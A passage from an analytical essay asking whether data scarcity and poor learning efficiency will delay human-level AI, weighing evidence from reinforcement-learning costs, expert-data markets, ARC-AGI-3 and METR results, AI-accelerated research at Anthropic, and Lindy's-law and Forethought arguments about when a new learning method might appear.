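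Some bits are more useful than others. Many of the bits in a page of text concern which name or synonym the writer chose, while the score concerns what the developer cares about. A success that had a one in a thousand chance carries about 10 bits, and the average per attempt is low because the other 999 attempts carry almost nothing. Developers can therefore get more information from the average attempt by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time. They can also score the parts of an attempt separately, so a program that has to pass 40 tests could in principle return 40 bits.

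Ord's argument is also more about computation than data. A company that runs a million attempts at a set of programming problems uses a lot of computation but hardly any human writing.

*Data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* raises a different doubt, citing a paper claiming that reinforcement learning with checkable answers gives language models no new abilities and makes their answers less varied, so that they do worse when allowed many tries. Reinforcement learning can teach new abilities, since Agent57 learned to play Atari games from random weights. But the paper's claim could well be true of shorter training runs on language models, which may mainly teach a model to do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

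### Is more of it affordable?

Bouchard says it is physically impossible to scale up the reinforcement learning of language models by as much again. Bouchard cites Ord's calculation that this would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and five times that is 150,000. Bouchard's numbers imply a millionfold increase, since a further step of the same size takes the million data centres to a trillion. Dividing 150,000 terawatt-hours by a million gives 0.15 for the present scale, which is what a 100-megawatt data centre uses in two months. That is believable for a large training run in 2025, so the numbers are consistent.

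Wiblin, also drawing on Ord, says that another leap in performance as large as the last one would take a further thousandfold increase. That would use 150 terawatt-hours, or 0.5% of the world's annual electricity. About 17 large nuclear reactors produce that much in a year, which is enormous for one training run but not physically impossible.

Both calculations also hold efficiency fixed. If effective computation kept growing 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold increase would take about three years and a millionfold increase about six. The trend may not apply to reinforcement learning, and Wiblin doubts that the growth in inputs can last much beyond 2032, because by then AI would be using a large share of the world's chips and electricity. But Bouchard hasn't shown that the trend will fail, as a claim of impossibility requires.

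A stronger worry is how much the extra computation would improve the models. Wiblin reports that over two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think about each question. A company pays for that thinking time whenever someone uses the model, so it can't keep increasing it tenfold. Wiblin's main reply to the pessimists is that AI companies have found something new to scale up each time returns fell, moving from pre-training to training on human preferences and then to reasoning. He says the fundamental unknown is whether they will do so again.

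### Buying expertise

Where a computer can't check the answer, companies pay experts to write sample answers, draw up marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Patel cites job listings at Mercor and Surge, two firms that supply training data, for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to produce template market research. The same firms help build training environments, which are simulated workplaces or tasks in which a model can practise and get a score.

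Patel says the industry needs hundreds of experts for each skill, earns billions of dollars a year, and will soon earn tens of billions. Most of that revenue presumably comes from AI companies, so it gives a rough idea of what they spend.

Hypothetically, if teaching a model one skill took 300 experts working 100 hours each at $100 an hour, it would cost $3 million, and a $3 billion budget would cover a thousand skills. That is little compared with the wages people earn for the work. But it is hard to know how many separate skills there are. A thousand might cover much of ordinary office work, or each might contain a hundred others that need their own experts.

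The size of this trade and Wiblin's account of 2025 both support Patel's view that data drives most progress. Many people in the industry had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would also become good at messier tasks, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but that mostly didn't happen. When later models seemed to get better at working on their own, Wiblin attributed this to their developer training them specifically on such tasks.

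The threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that Epoch reports may be compatible with Patel's view, though the two seem to conflict. Researchers measure that gain by how much less computation it takes to reach a given level of performance. Cleaner text and well-chosen examples would also reduce the computation, so some of the gain could come from better data rather than better learning.

### Training on a model's own output

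When real data is scarce, the cheapest substitute is text that a model writes, but training on it can make later models worse. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of real text, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 words. Each new model then learns only from the 1,000 words written by the model before it. There is a 37% chance that the word doesn't appear in the first model's text, in which case no later model can recover it. The chance that it disappears within ten rounds is 84%.

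Researchers call this model collapse. Longer samples protect that word, but rarer names, facts and phrases still disappear, so the text becomes blander with each round.

Synthetic text does this damage only when it replaces the real text. If half of every new training set is original writing, the word's frequency can never fall below one in 2,000. Yang and colleagues' rewritten documents also stayed close to real ones, and training on them improved the models. Synthetic data is safest when it has an outside check, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, because the check adds information that the model didn't have.

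Most subjects have no such check. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* says that nobody can reliably verify generated text on open-ended subjects, and lists this and lack of variety among the main obstacles to synthetic data. A company can generate a million essays on how to handle a difficult employee, but it would still have to pay experienced managers to say which ones give good advice.

### Skills that remain short of data

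Data is easiest to supply for programming and mathematics, because attempts cost little and a computer can check many of them. Customer service, routine legal work and much medical advice consist of short episodes, as Cotra pointed out, and companies can buy examples and marking schemes from people who do the work. Data for these skills costs money, but it exists or someone can make it.

Training data for physical work is harder to supply. It is usually clear within seconds whether a robot has dropped a cup, but each attempt takes up a machine and some real time. Simulation can supply many more attempts, if the simulated cup behaves like a real one. I expect this shortage to ease as robots become cheaper, if developers can keep them in use.

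Bouchard gives psychotherapy as an example of a skill with almost no data, because privacy prevents therapists from recording their sessions. Companies could partly solve this by paying patients and therapists who agree to be recorded. They would still have to wait months to see whether a patient improved, and even then it would be hard to tell which conversation helped. Closed-door business and government negotiations have the same problem, and the people involved have more reason to keep them secret.

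Data is hardest to supply for skills that take years to show results. A thousand computers can run 10,000 hour-long programming attempts in ten hours. Getting 10,000 scored attempts at running a company for ten years would require funding 10,000 companies and waiting a decade, and scoring each one only as a success or failure would yield at most 10,000 bits. Advice from experienced executives can replace some of those results, as Cotra suggested, but only to the extent that the executives know which decisions mattered.

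## Must human-level AI learn as efficiently as people do?

An AI system that needs much more data than people do may never get enough to learn some skills, such as running a company for ten years. Whether it could still count as human-level AI without those skills depends partly on what the term means.

### Learning a skill or having it

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. His definition, from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), accounts for what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise the same unfamiliar tasks for the same time, the one that ends up better at them is more intelligent by this definition. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence on this view, because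 a developer with unlimited training data can build a system that is excellent at many tasks but hopeless at new ones.

ARC Prize, which runs the tests, similarly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Bouchard also requires at least human data efficiency, and adds that only a system that efficient could plausibly automate all human labour.

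OpenAI defines AGI only in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company said the model probably marked the beginning of AGI. ARC Prize had just given the same model a nearly perfect score on its latest test but declined to call it AGI.

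If AGI must by definition learn as efficiently as a person, no system counts as AGI while the gap in learning efficiency remains. We can infer little about jobs or risks from that, because a system could do most people's work without meeting the definition. Under OpenAI's definition, the gap is at most evidence that a system isn't AGI, and a critic has to name valuable work that an inefficient learner can't do. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

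Doing essentially all cognitive work is a higher standard than OpenAI's "most". It has no explicit learning requirement either, but some of the work consists of learning. Bouchard's claim about automating all labour is therefore more useful to test than the definition, because the claim could turn out to be false.

### Paying once for training

The main reason to think efficiency doesn't matter is Patel's point that a company trains a model once and then spreads the cost over billions of uses. If T is the cost of training a skill, n is the number of times customers use it and r is the cost of running the model each time, then:

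cost per use = T/n + r

In the earlier hypothetical example, 300 experts taught a model one skill for $3 million. Suppose each use then costs 50 cents to run, and a person charges $50 for the same job.

| Number of uses | Training cost per use | Total cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3,000 | $3,000.50 |
| 61,000 | $49 | about $50 |
| 1 million | $3 | $3.50 |
| 1 billion | $0.003 | $0.50 |

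The model becomes cheaper than the person after about 61,000 uses. Training it can also cost less than training enough people to do the same work, though it may look wasteful. If training a person costs $5,000, training the model costs 600 times as much, or $3 million. But if each person does the job 1,000 times before moving on, doing it a million times requires 1,000 trained people, and training them costs $5 million.

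Fifty cents may be too high an estimate for simple jobs. Meta sells its Muse Ember model, designed for repetitive tasks, at $0.10 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At that price, reading a 10,000-token document costs a tenth of a cent, although the answer costs extra.

If the model needed ten times as much expert data, training would cost $30 million and the break-even point would rise to about 610,000 uses. Poor data efficiency therefore raises how common a task has to be before automating it is worthwhile, but it doesn't prevent automation in general.

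A reader of Patel's essay argued on Patel's website, Dwarkesh, that companies should build on what models do well instead of trying to make them learn as efficiently as people, since matching the brain might take $100 trillion of research. Patel agreed that it makes sense for companies to keep scaling a method that works, but said the comparison with people still helps identify what AGI would require. He added that a system with both human learning efficiency and the advantages of software would be far more powerful.

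### Rare, changing and local work

The calculation fails when there are too few uses to recover the cost of training. Car repair involves many rare cases because one car model can have thousands of variants. Partly (2026), a company that makes AI for repairers, tested whether general AI models with web access could identify a car's exact variant from its identification number. The best one succeeded for 20% of cars, compared with 95% for Partly's own model.

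This is a vendor's test of its own product. Partly's model can also use licensed data from manufacturers, so learning doesn't explain the whole difference. But the company closed the gap by training for six years on data about millions of cars, which is worthwhile only because so many cars need repair. A trade with a few hundred customers worldwide would be less likely to attract that investment.

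Tasks that change quickly pose a similar problem, because the developer has to recover the training cost before the skill goes out of date. Suppose customers use the $3 million skill 10,000 times a month and the rules change every three months. The model saves about $1.5 million before they change, half of what the training cost. But if an update costs a tenth as much as the original training, it adds only $10 to the cost of each use. For such tasks, the cost of updating a model therefore matters more than the cost of training it from scratch.

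The hardest case is knowledge that is useful in only one workplace. A new employee learns which records to trust, why the last project failed and which client hates phone calls. No AI company can collect that data in advance, and perhaps only one customer would pay for it. The model has to learn these things from its input or keep useful notes.

A company could run thousands of copies of an AI in different workplaces and train a single model on what they learn, giving that model more experience than any employee. The company would have to remove clients' secrets before training, and a habit that works in one office may be a mistake in another.

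As Patel says, the question of how much ordinary office work is like this is more about jobs than about AI research. He thinks software engineers deal every day with problems far from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes their work more valuable.

### Birds and aeroplanes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo argues that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. A bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would probably soon die, but aeroplanes fly well. Evolution favoured animals that learn quickly, because an animal that needed ten times as much experience would have a much longer childhood, with more time for predators to kill it. An AI in training doesn't face that danger. People might therefore learn efficiently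 even if a simple network with much more data could do the same work.

Kokotajlo says the objection works only if critics can show both that AI needs to learn from as little data as people do and that researchers won't achieve this soon after they have enough computation. He sketches how they might argue this. Transformative systems would do jobs like managing corporations, leading armies and designing chips. By the time a slow learner had enough experience of one of these jobs, the world would have changed or the learner would have made many expensive mistakes. Researchers have already tried for decades to make learning more efficient, and bigger networks close only part of the gap.

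Kokotajlo called this a good argument but was not persuaded. He hadn't checked its factual claims, and some seemed false to him. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that a flying machine needed a bird's energy efficiency, or that controlling one in the air would take much longer to work out. Aeroplanes did not need a bird's efficiency, and engineers solved the control problem quickly.

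As Kokotajlo himself says, one successful invention is weak evidence about another. The comparison works best when a company can buy more of whatever its machine uses inefficiently, such as fuel for an airline or programming attempts for an AI developer. But money can't speed up the results of running a company for ten years. So Kokotajlo's reply is convincing for common skills with quick feedback, but much less convincing for the jobs in his sketch.

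### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the ARC tests, comes closer than most benchmarks to measuring how much experience a trained system needs to learn a new task. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. The games require only very basic prior knowledge. ARC Prize tested them on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve every game.

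The scoring takes account of how many actions a player needs. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it. Each action gives the player a little more experience with the game, so a player who solves a level in fewer actions has learned from less. People can solve every game, but any one person may not do so efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

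In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard set-up, which gives every company's model the same simple interface. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter set-up, which lets a model use memory features its developer designed for it.

In the Standard set-up, a model can carry forward notes it writes, but it loses its private reasoning between moves. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long. In July, OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had to work out each game again after every move because the official set-up discarded its reasoning. That set-up also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

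ARC Prize uses the Standard set-up to compare companies on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed in it. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with a person, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But comparisons between models have to use the same set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score came from the Standard set-up.

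With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it could solve the games. Astra's notes recorded objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand, which amounted to a simple world model of each game.

This result seriously weakens the argument that a system that trains slowly must also learn slowly on the job. Cotra predicted in 2020 that SGD might find a network that learns more efficiently than SGD does, and in these games SGD seems to have found one.

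Astra still doesn't satisfy Chollet's definition, which also takes account of what a system learned beforehand. Its training covered far more material than any person could read, and the score can't be used to tell how much practice it had at similar games. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize warns that they lack the complexity of the real world. Learning a job over several months is much harder than learning a puzzle in a few hundred moves, and a summary of the job's history may leave out something that later matters.

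### Longer tasks and harder judgements

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

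A company can't necessarily leave a model with a 16-hour horizon alone for two days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 with a horizon of about 12 hours for a 50% chance of success, with a margin of error from 5 to 61 hours, but only about 70 minutes for an 80% chance.

A time horizon measures what a trained model can do and is weak evidence of how quickly the model learned to do it. It is therefore mainly relevant to definitions like OpenAI's. But long tasks usually involve some learning. For example, anyone who spends two days repairing an unfamiliar program has to learn how it works.

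Statisticians have questioned the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but recent models are well past 30 minutes.

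ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty about the human completion times affects the results. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. For Opus 4.6, that would put the horizon between about 5 and 28 hours.

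In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models kept getting better at work that a computer can check, but were weaker at tasks that require judgement. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

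Mathematics is the clearest success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult research-level problems with answers a computer can check. In November, Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentioned a claimed proof, produced with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A correct proof would show that a model can go well beyond its training data without learning from data as efficiently as people do, at least where it can check its own steps.

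AI models are getting better at ordinary office work but are still unreliable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes a test in which models must find and use the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so it got more than a third of them wrong at least once.

### Driving and robots

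Driving should suit the copying argument better than almost any other job, because millions of people do it and a company can put the same trained network in every car. Self-driving cars needed far more data than a learner driver does, but Waymo's cars now carry passengers with no one at the wheel. Some people conclude that a machine can replace a person without handling new situations as well.

Bouchard replies that a parked car is safe too, so a good safety record doesn't prove that a car drives as well as a person. Waymo limits its cars to particular areas, while human drivers go almost anywhere. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that remote staff are probably more involved than they appear.

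These are good reasons not to call the cars human-level drivers, but they don't rule out the cars replacing much human labour. If one remote worker could look after twenty cars, the company would need only a twentieth as many people, even though the cars still couldn't handle everything. That would satisfy someone who defines human-level AI as doing most of the work, but not someone who requires it to do essentially all of it.

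Robots have made less progress, despite the millions of hours of demonstrations companies have collected. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. At that rate, someone else would have to handle 40 of every 1,000 parts. A factory repeats the same job in the same place, so it can justify a lot of training. Every kitchen is different, so a household robot is a better test of whether more data can substitute for faster learning. A system could fail that test and still do all the cognitive work people do, much of which doesn't need hands.

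### Can slow learners do AI research?

AI companies plan to automate AI research before they solve the efficiency problem. Patel doubts that we can assume this will work, because the automated researchers would lack the kind of learning they need to discover. One reader on Dwarkesh calls the plan circular, and another answers that an inefficient system could still find an efficient method through an extensive search. The second reader is right that the plan isn't contradictory, since evolution produced the human brain through slow trial and error.

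Much of AI research also suits current models. Writing code and running experiments produces results within hours or days, and a computer can often score them. But it may take years to find out whether a researcher chose a worthwhile question.

The delay also makes this skill hard to train, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. In a small example of such work, METR had models design tests, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist cited in the same article, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

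The evidence from inside the companies is more favourable to AI. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers still directed the work.

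This was more than many informed people had expected. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't anticipated a substantial acceleration. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration." Zvi also reports that OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be the first model it has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

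In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the evidence from OpenAI and Google very differently. He says the tasks AI can complete in those companies' real research are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. The length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published less detail. His account and METR's could both be true, since researchers can get a lot of help from an assistant they trust only with short tasks.

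In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but even if the figure were accurate, the company as a whole would not be 12 times as fast. Suppose AI makes half of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The whole process is then about 1.85 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.5/12)), which is close to METR's measurement.

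In this example, making the first half infinitely fast would raise the overall speedup only to 2x. Any further acceleration would have to come from the other half, which might include choosing questions, judging results and waiting for large experiments to finish. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, but according to Zvi, Anthropic removed the analysis of several possible bottlenecks from the published version.

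## If a new learning method is needed, how long would the delay be?

If models trained by gradient descent stop short of human level, the brain is still a good reason to expect human-level AI at some point, since researchers can try to copy how it learns or find another method that learns as well. Even Bouchard, one of the most sceptical writers on the subject, accepts in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* that researchers will eventually solve the remaining problems, barring catastrophe.

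This kind of existence proof doesn't show when the discovery will come. In the late 1930s, physicists worked out that nuclear fusion powers the Sun, and nearly ninety years later nobody sells electricity from a fusion reactor. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, then went from the first powered flight to the Moon in 66 years.

The brain's existence also doesn't prove that its learning method would run well on computers. Cotra estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly what one high-end AI chip can do. Memory is the harder part. At one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, a brain-sized network would take up 100 terabytes, enough to fill the fast memory of several hundred chips. The chips would also spend much of their time moving weights to and from that memory, whereas a synapse stores its strength where it is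 used. Byrnes thinks the right method would need far less hardware than this.

### Counting from the last breakthrough

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the delay from the dates of earlier advances. He assumed for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI. If the missing advance has to be as large as the transformer, the last one of that size came nine years earlier, in 2017. If it has to be as large as modern deep learning, the last one came sixteen years earlier, in 2010.

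He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. Here the thing that has lasted is the gap since the previous breakthrough. Suppose we have no idea whether we are near the beginning of the gap or near its end, so that the share of it already behind us is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If T years have passed and t years remain, that share is T/(T + t). A longer wait means a smaller share, and the chance that an evenly spread number falls below T/(T + t) is T/(T + t) itself. So:

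chance of waiting more than t years = T/(T + t)

Solving for t gives a 25% chance that the wait is shorter than T/3, a 50% chance that it is shorter than T, and a 25% chance that it is longer than 3T. For an advance as large as the transformer, these times are 3, 9 and 27 years. For one as large as deep learning, they are about 5, 16 and 48 years.

Alexander emphasises the early end of the range. He says someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should still allow a 25% chance of getting it within three to five years, which is about when people who expect language models to succeed think AGI will arrive. He therefore argues that needing a new paradigm is no excuse for ignoring the risks of AI. But the same formula gives a 25% chance that the advance comes after 2053, or after 2074 if it has to be as large as deep learning. It also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years in the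 first case and 144 years in the second.

### Which breakthrough to count from

Both of Alexander's examples kept gradient descent. Replacing it would be a larger change, so the better comparison may be the 1986 paper on backpropagation, or the multi-layer perceptron, which Alexander dates to 1967. He also lists smaller advances, such as training models to reason step by step, which came in 2024.

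| An advance as large as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 25% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Backpropagation (1986) | 40 | 13 years | 40 years | 120 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

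Moving a date by a few years makes little difference. Many people date modern deep learning from 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and using that date lowers the median from 16 years to 14. The choice of row matters much more, and the formula gives no basis for choosing one. Someone who thinks current methods need a small addition will pick the top of the table, while someone who thinks gradient descent is the wrong foundation will pick the bottom.

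The rule also gives strange answers close to a breakthrough. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a median wait of 42 years for the next comparable advance, but Alexander dates deep learning to 2010. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given an 89% chance of another advance as large by 2026, but by Alexander's count there hasn't been one. These cases don't refute the rule, because it assumes that we look at a random moment and both of these are unusual. But they show how little information it uses, since its only input is one date.

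A more serious problem is that Alexander counts the wait for one advance of a given size, and that advance may not be the one AI needs. The transformer was a huge success that left most of the data gap in place. We can extend the formula to several advances by assuming that breakthroughs arrive at random, at a steady but unknown rate. The chance of at least k of them within t years is then:

(t/(T + t))^k

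With T = 9 and k = 1, this gives the same figures as before. If AI needs two advances as large as the transformer, there is a 25% chance of having both within 9 years, a 50% chance within 22, and a 25% chance of waiting more than 58. If it needs six, the median wait is 73 years.

### Would companies find it quickly once they looked?

Alexander thinks his figures are, if anything, too long. He expects the growing number of researchers to make up for the lack of easy discoveries left, and AI to speed up the search further. He also expects the new method to be put to use soon after it is discovered. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he says most of that time went into scaling up, and companies now have the computers. He is right if the new method suits those computers. A method that needed different chips, or several rounds of settling for each example, would take longer to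 catch up with transformers, which engineers have spent nine years making faster.

His other argument is that companies have had little reason to look for a replacement, because scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have. Deep learning is a partial precedent. The networks that succeeded around 2012 used methods from the 1980s, and the main changes were bigger datasets and faster chips. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* is similarly optimistic, doubting that the missing ingredients will look very exotic next to current algorithms. But a few months would be enough only if someone has already thought of the right method. A reader replying on Astral Codex Ten agreed that the full search won't begin until scaling stalls, but suggested that companies such as Sutskever's start-up are already looking.

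The delay also depends on how much of the gap a new method has to close. Another reader thought that AI able to keep learning on the job would cause a crisis well before it matched people, even if it needed 100 times as many repetitions. A third replied that nobody could work with such a system, because an employer would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten, and correct a mistake 200 times before it changed its behaviour. That objection is fair where a person has to do the teaching, but it matters much less where the system can practise on its own or where thousands of copies can combine what they learn.

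### Could AI discover the method?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the most detailed case that AI systems will find a data-efficient method themselves. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, separates three kinds of data shortage:

- quantity, when a developer needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles
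- quality, when the data teaches the right skill but not to a high enough standard, as when a model needs expert solutions to hard mathematics problems
- coverage, when the data leaves out a skill altogether, such as operating the machines in a factory

Forethought expects companies to keep scaling until AI matches people at AI research. It calls this point parity, when a company would make about as much progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers. Forethought expects the AI systems to then improve their own software very quickly inside data centres, and later to learn the thousands of separate jobs in the economy.

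Forethought argues that having too little data wouldn't stop the rapid improvement, because better software can reach the same ability with less data and computation. Researchers can also reuse the same data for every experiment. Some improvements work only in larger training runs, which might also need more data, but Forethought treats that as a shortage of computing power, which it thinks could well prevent the rapid improvement.

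The AI researchers could try to make learning more efficient by improving training from scratch, giving models a richer memory for learning in context, generating better synthetic data or looking for an entirely new method. Forethought isn't sure that training from scratch would reach human efficiency, but expects some combination of these approaches to succeed. After that, collecting the data for ordinary jobs would be quick. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce over 300 years of experience in four months. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year, though it accepts that companies might refuse to share the data that gives them an advantage.

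### Do learning methods carry over to new subjects?

A learning method that AI systems developed using programming tasks and puzzles might fail in a hospital. Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can learn either game. Engineers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for survival on the savanna, but people also use it to study string theory.

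These examples show that a method can work in a new subject, but not that it stays efficient there. AlphaZero needed an enormous amount of practice, and every game it learned had exact rules that a computer could simulate. EfficientZero V2 uses the same algorithm for every Atari game, but it learns many quickly and makes almost no progress in others, such as Private Eye. The human example is stronger, although people also invented writing, notation and schools that suit the way they learn.

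Forethought's practical suggestion is more convincing than the examples. AI researchers could develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and on a few real jobs, and keep changing it until it transferred well. A company could test its method on accountancy before relying on it, which evolution never did with human learning, and would discover a failure like the one on Private Eye fairly early.

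### The paradigm tax

Forethought expects data to slow the process. Current models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such writing would exist. Adding the system's paper about it to the next model's training data wouldn't help much, because the model learns inefficiently and would need many examples of the idea in different settings. AI might therefore match people at using today's techniques, then fall behind them again at using techniques it had invented. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax.

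High-quality data would also become harder to get. Companies can now pay experts for demonstrations, but once AI surpasses the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks AI could do this by thinking for longer or by setting itself problems with answers it can check. Forethought would be surprised if the two difficulties together more than doubled the length of the rapid phase.

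It also argues that they wouldn't stop progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months, and the tax makes each take 50% longer. They would then take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each would still take half as long as the one before. But this assumes the tax stays about the same. If the tax instead multiplied the original durations by 1.5, 3 and 6, because each new method was further from anything people had written about, every improvement would take 18 months. Forethought expects companies to avoid this by making learning efficient enough that models no longer depend on human writing.

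### The assumption that AI first matches human researchers

All of this assumes that AI matches human researchers, and someone who thinks gradient descent will be a false start can deny that current methods will reach that point. Forethought doesn't claim that they will, and says data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, since there is plenty of code to learn from but little data that shows good research judgement. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

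Forethought's argument therefore counters the view that a lack of data would hold AI back even after it matched human researchers. We can't use it to estimate how long the delay would be if current methods never got AI to that point. The paradigm tax would also be largest in that case, because AI would have learned the least about a method that works on a completely different basis from those in its training data.

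AI may still shorten the search even if it doesn't reach parity. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI, though the company's pace could be from 1.3 to 3 times its earlier pace. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

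METR concluded that no major bottleneck would stop progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and said it had no confidence in the conclusion. Even if it were correct, a one-year forecast would be little evidence about a method that might take twenty years to find.

### Why the search might take decades

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas and that people have found only a few of them. Evolution found its ideas by trying a huge range of designs over a very long time. The feedback was also rich, because each design had to grow into a working mind through years of experience. Researchers have tried far fewer designs and have usually judged them on much narrower tests.

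On this view, an AI's growing list of skills is weak evidence that it has the necessary ideas. Tsvi points to its poor data efficiency and poor performance on truly new problems. He says a child forms its own concept of a chair and then learns the word for it, while a language model mostly copies concepts that people have already put into words. He argues only that AGI isn't extremely likely within ten years. His opponent, Abram Demski, estimates a chance of about 50% for rapidly self-improving AI by 2029.

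Demski replies, much as Wiblin does, that AI companies have changed course whenever a method reached its limits. This is good evidence that they can find additions to gradient descent, but the methods they turned to still use it. He also changed his mind about data efficiency because of BabyLM, where he says small models reached roughly the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. He may have read too much into the result, since those models succeeded mainly at grammar.

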